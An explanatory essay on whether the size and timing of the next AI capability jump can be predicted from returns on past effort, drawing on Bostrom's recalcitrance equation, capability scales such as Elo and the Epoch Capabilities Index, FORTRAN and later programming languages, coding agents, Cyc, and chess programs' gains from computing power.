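# Can the speed of the next jump in AI capability be predicted from the effort that earlier gains took?

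## What it means to predict an AI jump from effort

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when. Some forecasters survey experts, some extend a trend in past test results, and some start from effort, meaning the researchers' time, money, computing power or data that developers put into their systems. Starting from effort is appealing because developers know roughly what they put into earlier systems and how much better each one performed. Dividing the gain by the effort gives a rate of return, which might also hold for the next advance.

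The strong form of the idea is that this ratio is enough to predict the speed of the next jump. "Speed" can refer to three different forecasts. The first is how much better the next system will be than the present one. The second is when that system will arrive. The third concerns the human range, which runs from a beginner to the best human on a task, and is how long a machine that has matched the average person will take to match the best. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. For example, someone might correctly predict how much a tenfold increase in computing power will improve a system, but be wrong by three years about when anyone will build the computers.

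### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked how long a machine of human-level intelligence would take to become radically superintelligent:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, defines optimization power as the effort anyone applies to improving a system, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter through that effort. Recalcitrance is therefore the inverse of the return on effort, so when it is high, a lot of work produces only a small improvement. Bostrom thought it varied by route. Better public health and diet raise human intelligence, but with steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are also hard to improve, since the world spends enormous effort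 on running them better and becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. He found AI algorithms hard to judge, because their recalcitrance could be very low if a single insight were all that was missing.

The equation yields quite different futures depending on what recalcitrance does as intelligence rises. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked through two cases. In both, the effort has a part that comes from outside researchers and a part that grows in proportion to the system's own intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off at a constant and growth is merely linear. Benthall's reason for expecting a rise is that a system would pick the easy improvements before it had to search for harder ones, though he did not regard this as decisive.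 (Whether AI systems that do AI research would escape such limits is a dispute of its own.)

Critics have also complained that the formula is empty. *Superintelligence 6* marks it "true by definition", and *What is optimization power, formally?*, an online post, objects that the book explains optimization power only through the other two terms, which are equally vague. Benthall notes that Bostrom supplied no units for any of the three. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of the book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that Bostrom offered his equations "for illustration only" and treated one-dimensional intelligence as a simplification. That is a fair defence of Bostrom, but it does not help anyone forecast with the formula. A forecaster has to divide measured effort by measured progress to find how recalcitrant the problem has been so far. The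 equation does not guarantee that the next stretch will be equally recalcitrant, or that recalcitrance will change in a regular way, so the forecaster has to make an empirical assumption that one or the other will hold.

There is some reason to doubt that effort predicts progress. The reading-group guide compares a chart of government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply in the early 1980s, with several measures of progress in those technologies. It reports "surprisingly little relationship", and some of the progress curves were almost straight. The comparison was quick and covered only one field, and public funding may have been a small part of the total effort or may have taken a long time to have an effect. Still, a sharp rise in one visible input does not necessarily lead to a sharp rise in output.

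### Return per unit and return per doubling

Even when effort and gain are known exactly, a forecaster has to choose which ratio to use. Suppose a developer's total effort on a system reaches 1, 2, 4 and then 8 units, and the system scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 points at those stages.

| Total effort | Score | Gain since last stage | Gain per added unit of effort | Gain per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
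| 1 | 10 | | | |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 40 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |

The return per unit falls from 10 points to 2.5, so the developer's progress seems to be stalling, but the return per doubling stays the same. Both columns are correct. They differ because each doubling takes twice as many units as the one before.

The choice changes the forecast. Suppose the developer plans to go to 16 units, and three forecasters extrapolate from "the ratio of past gain to past effort". The first uses the return per doubling and expects a score of 50. The second applies the latest return per added unit, 2.5 points, to the 8 new units and expects 60. The third divides the whole score by the whole effort, gets 5 points per unit, and expects 80.

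*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models the growth rate of technology as a power function of the number of researchers, with growth slowing as technology advances and ideas become harder to find. It also considers an alternative in which growth depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. If a field goes from 1,000 researchers to 16,000, the power function with an exponent of 1 makes progress 16 times as fast, at least until ideas become harder to find. The logarithmic version makes it about 1.4 times as fast. Past data may not be enough to tell which is right if the number of researchers has never changed by anything close to a factor of 16.

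### From a ratio to a speed

Return per doubling is the more useful of the two ratios wherever the record looks like the one in the table, but it has no time in it. Ten points per doubling is compatible with ten points a month and with ten points a century. The missing part is how fast effort grows:

speed = return per doubling × doublings of effort per year

If the developer in the example doubles total effort every 6 months, the score rises by 20 points a year. If effort doubles every 12 months, the same return per doubling produces 10 points a year. The score reaches 50 after 6 months at the faster rate or 12 months at the slower one, and 70 after 18 or 36 months.

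The growth of effort can also change without first showing up in the ratio. Suppose that the developer, having reached a total of 8 units, adds a constant 8 units every year from then on. The next doubling takes one year, the following one two years, and the third four. Progress slows from 10 points a year to 5 and then to 2.5, while the return per doubling stays at 10. Forecasting the date therefore largely means forecasting budgets, chip supply and hiring, which depend on causes that aren't in any record of past returns.

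To predict how long a machine will take to cross the human range, a forecaster needs to know where the human levels fall on the machine's scale, as well as how fast the machine is improving. If the average person scores 45 on the invented test and the best person scores 75, the machine must gain 30 points. That takes three doublings of effort, or eighteen months at the faster pace and three years at the slower one.

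### Capability has no natural unit

So far the score has been a plain number, but for real AI systems that number is disputed because capability has no standard unit like the metre or the kilogram. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, explains the problem using temperature. Celsius is an interval scale. Each degree is the same amount of warming, so differences can be compared, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C because the zero is arbitrary. Kelvin has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too. Claims that AI is speeding up need at least an interval scale, and claims that a model is "twice as capable" need a ratio scale. The essay argues that most AI measures can reliably be used only to rank systems.

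In the invented example, whether returns per unit of effort diminish depends on the scale used for the scores. If we replace each score with 2 raised to the power of a tenth of the score, 10, 20, 30 and 40 become 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the order of the systems stays the same. The return per unit of effort no longer diminishes but stays at 2, and the return per doubling of effort, which used to be constant, doubles at every step.

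The common measures of capability differ in this way. Percent correct is the simplest, but it compresses progress at both ends, since a score of zero seldom means complete incapacity and no system can score above 100. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are based on results between players. A 100-point lead means about a 64 percent chance of winning at any skill level, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A steady climb in Elo is therefore an exponential climb in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This does little harm in games, where being good and winning are nearly the same thing, but it can mislead elsewhere. A model with thousand-to-one odds of outscoring another on coding tests need not be a thousand times better at coding.

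Forecasts of AI often use two newer measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

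The ECI's zero and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It still describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not change linearly with ECI points, and that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

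The y-axis essay disputes the linearity. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. On the standard curve, going from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit of capability and going from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. Those distances depend on the choice of curve, though the essay concedes that other plausible curves would give much the same broad picture. Its more serious objection is that the tests have changed. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, on average, which could make steady progress look like acceleration. The author calls the evidence for this "far from conclusive", which seems right, but a change in the return between two periods may still partly reflect a change in the tests.

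A forecaster could honestly report very different returns on one doubling of training computing power, depending on the measure of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a relationship in which one doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. The paper defines capability as the exponential of the index, so the same doubling multiplies capability by about 90. At Epoch's rate of 5 points per doubling of time horizon, the 4.5-point gain multiplies the length of task by about 1.9.

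Time horizons raise the same problem within a single measure. The y-axis essay lists 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that gain of 426 is larger than all earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, it is one step among many, an advance of about 1.3.

A forecast of when a machine will pass a definite human level does not depend on the scale, provided that the forecaster converts the whole curve rather than drawing a new straight line on the new scale. On the doubled-up version of the invented scale, the gap between the average person and the best person is a factor of eight instead of 30 points, which makes the human range sound much wider. Crossing it still takes three doublings of effort, and so the same number of months. The choice of scale does affect which pattern looks simple enough to extend. Bostrom doubted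 that a number could tell us much more about a future AI. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he imagines learning that one will have an IQ of 6,455, and remarks that nobody would know what such a system could actually do.

### Elasticity and r

Economists often express a return as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If 1 percent more effort produces half a percent more output, the elasticity is 0.5. Converting dollars to euros, or hours to days, doesn't change the elasticity, but taking the logarithm or exponential of a measure does. In the invented example, the elasticity of the original score to effort falls from about 1.4 at the first stage to about 0.4 at the last, while the elasticity of the exponential version is 1 throughout. Cunningham and colleagues give the same warning about their own estimate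 of 6.5 for the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, because its size depends on their choice to use the exponential of the ECI.

One alternative to measuring capability is to measure the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that amount, so if a new training method reaches last year's level with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Computing power, unlike capability, has a natural unit, so "twice as efficient" has a plain meaning. But efficiency only measures how much less computing power an old level of performance now takes, so it doesn't by itself predict how capable the next system will be.

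Research on efficiency has its own version of the ratio, known as the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive it from a law of motion that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. With A for efficiency and E for research effort, the law reads:

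growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress goes when more people work at once, and it falls below 1 if they get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. The ratio λ/β is r. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side must stay constant. This happens only when growing effort speeds up progress exactly as much as harder ideas slow it down, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Therefore, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

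This gives forecasters a shortcut, since two growth rates are far easier to find than two exponents. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the equality is exact only while efficiency grows at a constant rate. They do not expect it to hold if AI systems begin to speed up their own development, which is the kind of jump that people most want to predict.

The prediction also depends on counting the right effort. Erdil and colleagues note that the input for a chess program could be the few people who work on leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. When a field is young, the narrow count often grows much faster, which lowers the estimate of r. Researchers may leave out an input, such as the computing power that programmers use for experiments. Spending is also a misleading measure, because part of a doubled budget may go to higher wages and prices.

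A useful measure of effort should at least predict progress better than a model in which effort has no influence (λ = 0). In practice, they report, often no available measure does. This does not show that effort is irrelevant, because when effort and efficiency both climb smoothly, a model that includes effort and a model based only on the passage of time fit the past about equally well. Their predictions diverge only when the growth of effort changes.

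### What a fair test needs

Testing the claim on any past advance therefore requires four figures: the effort, the gain, the prior ratio, and the forecast that ratio would have produced. The effort figure needs a statement of what it counts and over which years, and the gain needs a named yardstick. The prior ratio must use only the record from before the advance, because otherwise the forecast would rely on the result it is meant to predict. The forecast is then compared with what happened, separately for size and date. In the invented example, the prior ratio is 10 points per doubling of effort and effort doubles every six months, so the forecast is a score of 50 half a year later. If the system takes two years to reach 50 because the money ran short, the forecast was right about the size of the advance but wrong by eighteen months about its date. If it reaches 80 after six months, the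 forecast had the right date but missed three-quarters of the gain.

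## Programming languages and hand-coded AI: what each step returned

Programming languages make a simple first test because effort and gain can both be measured in programmers' hours. A processor executes machine code, which consists of numerical instructions that each do something very small, such as adding two numbers. Assembly language gives those instructions names that people can remember, but the programmer still writes about one line for each. In a high-level language, one line can stand for many instructions, and a program called a compiler translates the lines into machine code. The latest step is coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs from a description of the task in ordinary language.

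### FORTRAN

Before 1954 almost all programmers worked in machine code or assembly, according to *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981). John Backus led the IBM group that created FORTRAN, the first widely used high-level language. He recalled that a programmer in the early 1950s had to fit both program and data into a tiny memory and use every available trick to make the program run fast enough to justify its cost (Backus, 1976). Programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer did, and debugging (finding and fixing errors) took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. Together, programming and debugging could account for three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer.

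Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) report in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* that they expected FORTRAN to reduce coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the job it had been. The compiler took them 18 staff-years over two and a half years and contained about 25,000 instructions.

The best measurement of the saving came from the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of its jobs in both assembly and FORTRAN. Using those records, Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. He also reported that one FORTRAN statement produced seven machine instructions on average, and that elapsed programming time had often fallen by a factor of ten. The fourfold saving is the most reliable of these figures because it is an average over many jobs and includes the computer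 time used for debugging. However, it did not come from an experiment, and the company may have chosen FORTRAN for the jobs best suited to the language.

Backus and his colleagues had earlier published a more flattering example. After a one-day course, a programmer spent four hours writing a job in 47 statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 instructions. He estimated that coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. The group warned that a single job is seldom a good measure of a system, particularly when the system's developers chose it.

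Backus's group, which wrote FORTRAN for the IBM 704, regarded the design of the compiler as the real challenge, and most of the effort went there rather than into making programs easy to write. Earlier systems had already made programming easier, but they slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. Their programs spent most of their running time on floating-point arithmetic (calculation with very large, very small or fractional numbers), which the computers of the day could do only through long subroutines, and this hid other inefficiencies. The IBM 704 had floating-point arithmetic built in and did it about ten times faster, so any other inefficiency in a translated program would now be obvious. The group feared that customers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

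A rival compiler shows how much this choice affects the ratio of effort to gain. In a 1978 talk, printed as *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus recalled his annoyance with the computer scientist Alan Perlis, whose team had built a simpler compiler named IT. Perlis liked to ask why FORTRAN had taken 25 staff-years (a higher figure than the group's own 18) when one of his graduate students had written an IT compiler in a single summer. By those figures, IT took about a hundredth of the effort, but Perlis's team, unlike the FORTRAN group, did not try to make its compiler produce efficient programs. IT achieved far more for the effort if the gain is only the programmer's time, but the comparison is of little use if the gain includes the speed of the finished program.

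Experience with earlier systems was a poor guide to FORTRAN's success. Programmers who had used those slow systems concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming, and most customers who heard Backus's plans in 1954 and 1955 did not believe him. A ratio calculated from the earlier systems would also have been a poor guide, because they had made programming easier but programs slower, while FORTRAN offered both ease and speed. The FORTRAN group came close to predicting the size of the gain. It expected costs to fall to under a fifth, and later records showed a fall to about a quarter. The group had no past ratio to go on, and Backus admits that its promise of fast programs was a matter "more of faith than of knowledge".

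The group was much less accurate about the date. It told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and according to Backus it kept giving that estimate until it finished in April 1957, more than two years later. Customers then adopted FORTRAN quickly, and by the autumn of 1958 it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 IBM 704s whose owners had the system.

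### Later languages

Many programming languages followed FORTRAN, but few researchers measured how much time each one saved. *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (Prechelt, 2000) is useful because it compares 80 versions of the same program, written by 74 programmers. The program turned telephone numbers into words, using a dictionary of 73,113 words and a fixed code that matched letters to digits. Forty versions were in C, C++ or Java, conventional languages in which the programmer declares each variable and compiles the program before running it. The other forty were in Perl, Python, Rexx or Tcl, scripting languages that leave more of this detail to the computer.

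The median programmer needed 10.0 hours in the conventional languages and 3.1 hours in the scripting languages. The conventional programs were typically two to three times as long as the scripts. Prechelt found no clear difference in reliability, but the scripts used about twice as much memory as the C and C++ programs and took five to ten times as long to load the dictionary.

Only the conventional programs came from a controlled experiment. Master's students wrote them in 1997 and 1998 while an experimenter recorded their hours, and the programs had to pass an acceptance test. The scripts came from volunteers who answered a call on internet newsgroups in 1999 and reported their own times. Prechelt explains in a longer report, *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl* (2000), that some volunteers had thought about the problem for days before they started timing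 themselves. The volunteers also had better test data than the students. They had read in the call that they should expect much less work than in C or Java, which may have lowered their estimates.

Prechelt checked the reported times against an old rule of thumb that programmers write about the same number of lines per hour in any language. If the volunteers had badly understated their hours, their hourly output would have looked implausibly high. But the median for six of the seven languages was between 22 and 31 lines an hour, and only about four of the scripts fell outside the range he had measured among the students. He concluded that scripting languages had about a twofold advantage, a more cautious estimate than the raw ratio of 3.2.

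The rule may also explain why languages save time, since a programmer who writes half as many lines finishes in about half the time. A table by the software analyst Capers Jones, which Prechelt used, lists how many lines each language needs for one "function point", a standard unit of what a program does. C needs 91, C++ and Java need 53, and Perl needs 21. The rule does not extend to assembly, which Prechelt names as an exception. For example, each FORTRAN statement replaced seven instructions, but the cost fell only by a factor of four.

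The programmer mattered as much as the language. When Prechelt split each group into a faster and a slower half, the slower half's median time was 2.1 times the faster half's in C and C++, 2.6 times in Java and 3.0 times in the scripting languages. The average gain from a new language is therefore a weak predictor of what one person or team will gain from it.

Someone who expected a new kind of language to match FORTRAN's fourfold saving would have overestimated the saving from scripting languages by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. The comparison is loose, since Prechelt measured scripts against C, C++ and Java on one small task. FORTRAN's record also would not have helped predict when the four scripting languages would arrive. They appeared between 1979 and 1991, more than twenty years after FORTRAN, and Prechelt did not measure the effort of creating them.

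### Brooks's argument that later steps must return less

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a reason to expect shrinking returns in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He distinguished the essential difficulty of software, which is deciding exactly what a program must do and how its pieces fit together, from the accidental difficulty that comes from the tools, such as having to express a formula as a series of machine instructions. Brooks credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, but he thought the gain came from removing accidental difficulty, which can be removed only once. Eliminating all the accidental work that remained would make programmers ten times as productive only if it took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. He predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring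 a tenfold improvement within a decade.

Backus wrote in 1958 that programming and debugging usually made up between half and three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem in assembly. If FORTRAN cut that part fourfold, the total would fall by much less than a factor of four, and a second language that cut it fourfold again would reduce the total by even less.

| | Programming is half of the cost | Programming is three-quarters of the cost |
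|---|---|---|
| Whole job becomes cheaper by, after one fourfold saving | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| Further reduction from a second fourfold saving | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Most that any number of savings could achieve | 2 times | 4 times |

The tools in this example are equally good. The second returns less because the first has left it less to save.

Brooks's argument is weak because it depends on the size of the accidental part, which nobody has measured well. Backus thought that a great deal of it remained. In 1981 he called the statements of conventional languages "weak palliatives", and argued that programmers would already be using far more powerful languages if anyone had found a way to run them efficiently. The boundary between accidental and essential work is also unclear. Most of Prechelt's script programmers looked up words with a ready-made search structure that their languages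 provide. Programmers using other languages wrote the search by hand, although C++ and Java had similar structures in their libraries. The scripting languages had therefore led programmers to a simpler design as well as shortening the notation, and Brooks counted design as essential work.

### Coding agents

Brooks was sceptical that computers could write programs from a description of the problem. He cited the computer scientist David Parnas, who regarded "automatic programming" as a flattering name for whatever language was one level higher than the current one. Backus had been more hopeful in 1958. He expected that as machines took over more tasks that resemble thinking, people would be able to request programs more and more easily and briefly, roughly as they now can with coding agents.

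The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is an extreme example of what agents can do. A port carries an existing program over to a new language or platform, and this one covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. At the 22 to 31 lines an hour that was typical in Prechelt's study, one person would need about nine to twelve working years. That estimate is very rough, because Prechelt's programmers were designing something new, whereas a port has a finished program to copy. The comparison also leaves out the cost of computing and the hours people spent on supervision. Still, the difference would remain large even after a considerable correction.

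The port is compatible with Brooks's argument and may support it. The old program defines almost everything the new one must do, so most of the work is accidental in his sense. A tool that removes accidental work should do best on this kind of job. Refuting him would require agents to produce a similar gain in software that nobody had yet designed.

Two studies of ordinary software development found much smaller gains. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review, had risen to 2.09 times their baseline. In results reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

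The gap between activity and releases is what Brooks would have predicted. Suppose that AI made the writing of code 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else. A 30 percent rise in releases would then imply that writing code had been about 36 percent of the work behind a release. Even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only about 56 percent. This is no more than an illustration, because 180 percent is the top of the range and developers may have put more into each release instead of releasing more often. But it shows how a large gain at one stage can become a small one at the end. (AI companies' reports of how much of their own code AI now writes also concern the coding stage.)

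Brooks's limit might not hold for agents, because it applies to tools that remove only accidental work, and an agent can also propose a design, notice a contradiction in the requirements or write the tests. If agents become good at these tasks, the essential work will shrink too. The release figures cannot show whether this has begun, because they do not separate design from other causes of delay, such as review.

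### Cyc

High-level languages also allowed people to write larger AI programs. In 1958 Backus described a FORTRAN program to prove geometry theorems, which its programmers expected to reach about 16,000 machine instructions. Some of the people writing such programs felt the task would be virtually impossible in machine code. Programmers still wrote by hand each step or rule that the machine would follow.

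Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to reach general intelligence in this way. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. His staff wrote common-sense knowledge as statements in formal logic, so that a computer could draw conclusions from them. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to acquire most of the rest by reading.

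In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the work spent on Cyc at about 2,000 person-years over four decades, nearly six times the estimate. By then Cyc held tens of millions of statements. It could answer some complicated questions and show each step of its reasoning, and medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic used it to query patient records. It could not yet teach itself by reading, and people were still adding knowledge by hand.

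Cyc's staff appear to have produced far more than planned, so low productivity does not explain the failure. Lenat's estimate implied about 700 rules per person-year, and the final totals imply at least 10,000 statements per person-year, though the two counts are not strictly comparable because many of the statements were simple facts rather than general rules. The forecast failed at the next stage, where the rules were supposed to produce ability. Lenat had assumed that a certain quantity of knowledge would be enough for the system to start learning by itself, but no earlier project had come near that quantity, so he had no past results to extrapolate from. He and Marcus still saw value in Cyc, arguing that its traceable reasoning could make up for some of the unreliability of language models.

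### Why languages and neural networks are not one series

Neural networks use effort differently from machine code, FORTRAN and Python, so the four do not form a single line of progress. A better programming language raises output per programmer-hour, but the programmer still has to know a procedure before writing it down, and the finished program does what that procedure specifies. A neural network starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, which a computer changes repeatedly during training so that the network makes fewer errors on examples. Nobody writes down how to recognise a face or translate a sentence, and the developers may not find out what a network can do until they test it.

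The effort and returns for programming languages therefore cannbe measured on the same scale as those for neural networks. Developing a language takes staff-years and saves people hours on tasks they could already do. Networks require mostly computing power and data, and their return is a score on tasks that the developers may have no idea how to program. FORTRAN's fourfold saving cannot be converted into points on a test of reasoning. For networks, the relevant record is scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance. Languages help indirectly, because researchers write training programs in them, but a shorter training program does not produce a more capable network.

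Coding agents belong to both histories. Their abilities come from training, but they produce software, so researchers can measure their effect in hours and releases, as they would for a new language. Researchers could compare the time an agent saves with the time FORTRAN saved, but the result would not show how capable the next agent will be.

The useful part of the comparison is a way to forecast a tool's savings before the tool exists, using the share of the cost it will affect and how much it will cut that share. In 1957 Backus and his colleagues wrote that preparing a problem for the computer made up about two-thirds of the cost of solving it, and they had expected to cut coding and debugging to a fifth of its previous cost. If we treat those as the same work, the whole job should have become about 2.1 times cheaper. The later figures imply a reduction of between 1.6 and 2.3 times, so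 the forecast was good, and it needed no ratio from earlier languages. The method requires a fixed job with known parts and a realistic target for one of them. Someone planning to use coding agents in an existing business may have these, but someone forecasting what a new network will be able to do doesn't, because the list of tasks is part of what changes.

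## Chess and Go: effort, playing strength and the time taken to pass humans

Board games suit this kind of test better than programming languages do. The rules of chess and Go stayed the same while programs improved, and players already had a common scale of strength. Experimenters have also been able to measure the return on computing power directly, by running a program on a faster computer and counting how many more games it wins.

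### How Elo ratings work

The scale takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physicist who devised it for chess players. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 200 points, D/400 is 0.5 and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so the expected score is 1/1.32, or 0.76. If there are no draws, the stronger player has a 76 percent chance of winning each game. If draws are common, the same score might come from 52 wins and 48 draws in 100 games.

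The formula also works in reverse. Programmers play two versions of a program against each other and convert the score into a rating gap.

A beginner at chess has a rating of about 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts. The highest human rating it lists is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, from May 2014. Comparisons between people and programs are approximate, because programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs.

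### What faster computers added to chess programs

A traditional chess program tries each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on, then scores the positions it reaches with a formula its programmers wrote. Each move by either side is one level of the search. The number of positions grows so quickly that a program has to run about six times as fast to search one level deeper.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs tested how much deeper search helped his chess program Belle by playing it against a copy that searched further ahead but was otherwise identical. The copy that searched three levels ahead scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-level copy, a gap of about 240 Elo points. The four-level copy scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-level copy, a gap of about 170. The matches were so short that luck could easily explain the difference between the two gaps.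 *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports Thompson's overall finding as about 200 points per level for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, with smaller gains beyond seven levels. Searching one level deeper takes about a sixfold increase in speed, or 2.6 doublings, so 200 points per level is about 77 points per doubling.

Later tests covered a much wider range of computing power. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 online post, includes results for Houdini 3, a strong program from about 2013. Houdini played against a copy of itself that could examine half as many positions per move.

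| Positions examined per move | Elo points gained from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

Eleven doublings added 1,920 points, but a prediction based only on the first result and a constant return per doubling would have been about 3,300. The post also reports a test of Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, in which doubling the thinking time on a modern computer added only 14 points, although 100 games are too few to measure so small a gain well.

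Other tests also found that the gain from extra thinking time shrinks as thinking time grows. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a forum discussion of the program Komodo, one participant concluded that going from 3 to 6 seconds per move added about 90 points, and going from 30 to 60 seconds about 70. A formula in the same discussion implies 46 points for a doubling at the slow pace of a serious tournament. In test data from Stockfish's developers, reposted in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), running 1 percent faster adds 2.10 points in short games and 1.43 in longer ones. If every further 1 percent added as much, a doubling would add about 146 points in short games and 100 in longer ones. However, the developers recommend the estimate only for speed-ups below about 5 percent, far less than a doubling.

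Each doubling in chess therefore adds anywhere from almost nothing to about 300 points, depending on the program, the thinking time and the starting level. Many of these figures are probably too high, because they come from matches between a program and a slower copy of itself, which tend to produce larger gains than matches against other opponents.

### How much of the gain came from hardware

Although each program gained less from each further doubling, the best rating rose steadily. Grace found a gain of about 50 points a year over four decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the best ratings on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list as a straight line from 1984 to 2018, and reports no jump as large as ten years of earlier progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress. Programmers kept the rise steady by writing new programs that made better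 use of faster machines.

Grace attributes about half of the progress to hardware, but calls the estimates very noisy. In 2008, for example, the Swedish association moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a newer type of operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Other tests suggested that the extra cores and the new operating system could explain most of that gain, leaving 0 to 30 points for the doubled speed, compared with chess programmers' usual figure of 60. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place on the list at the same time, so the jump in the top rating came from both hardware and software.

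Software clearly contributed too. On equivalent hardware, Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points higher than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. An even split between hardware and software is also plausible. If computers double in speed every two years and each doubling adds 50 to 60 points, hardware accounts for 25 to 30 of the 50 points gained each year.

However, the split between hardware and software depends on which combinations one compares. The 2021 post estimates that Stockfish 8 would still be rated about 3,000 on a home computer from 1997, when IBM needed a supercomputer to beat the world champion. By that comparison, software accounts for almost all of the improvement. But programmers designed Stockfish 8 for fast machines and tested it on them, so some of the software progress might never have happened on slow ones. When hardware and software help each other in this way, there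 may be no correct way to divide the credit.

### The estimate of returns to research effort

Effort includes research as well as computing power. Erdil and colleagues estimated r, the returns to research effort, for chess using Stockfish, a free program that volunteers keep improving. Stockfish has unusually good records of both effort and progress.

They took 255 measurements of its rating between 2013 and 2024 and converted each gain in Elo into a gain in efficiency:

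efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain / 143)

A gain of 99 points counts as a doubling because a computer about twice as fast would produce the same improvement. The measure of effort is the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers on which the developers test proposed changes.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, but efficiency grew unevenly, with a jump in 2020 when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the full law of motion, with a random element that allows for upward jumps. They found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which give an r of about 0.83, roughly a third of the simple estimate.

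If the number of tests keeps growing by 23 percent a year, an r of 0.83 implies that efficiency will eventually grow by about 19 percent a year, while an r of 2.4 implies that it will continue growing by 55 percent.

The standard error of the estimate is 0.15, so two standard errors either side gives a range of about 0.53 to 1.13. (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an equivalent estimate of 1.07 for AI models, with a wider range of 0.45 to 2.52.) The real uncertainty is larger, partly because the conversion from Elo to efficiency is itself an estimate. The figure of 143 used for the conversion matches the Stockfish developers' result for longer games. Their result for short games would make it 210, which would shrink every gain in efficiency by about a third on a logarithmic scale and lower r to roughly 0.56.

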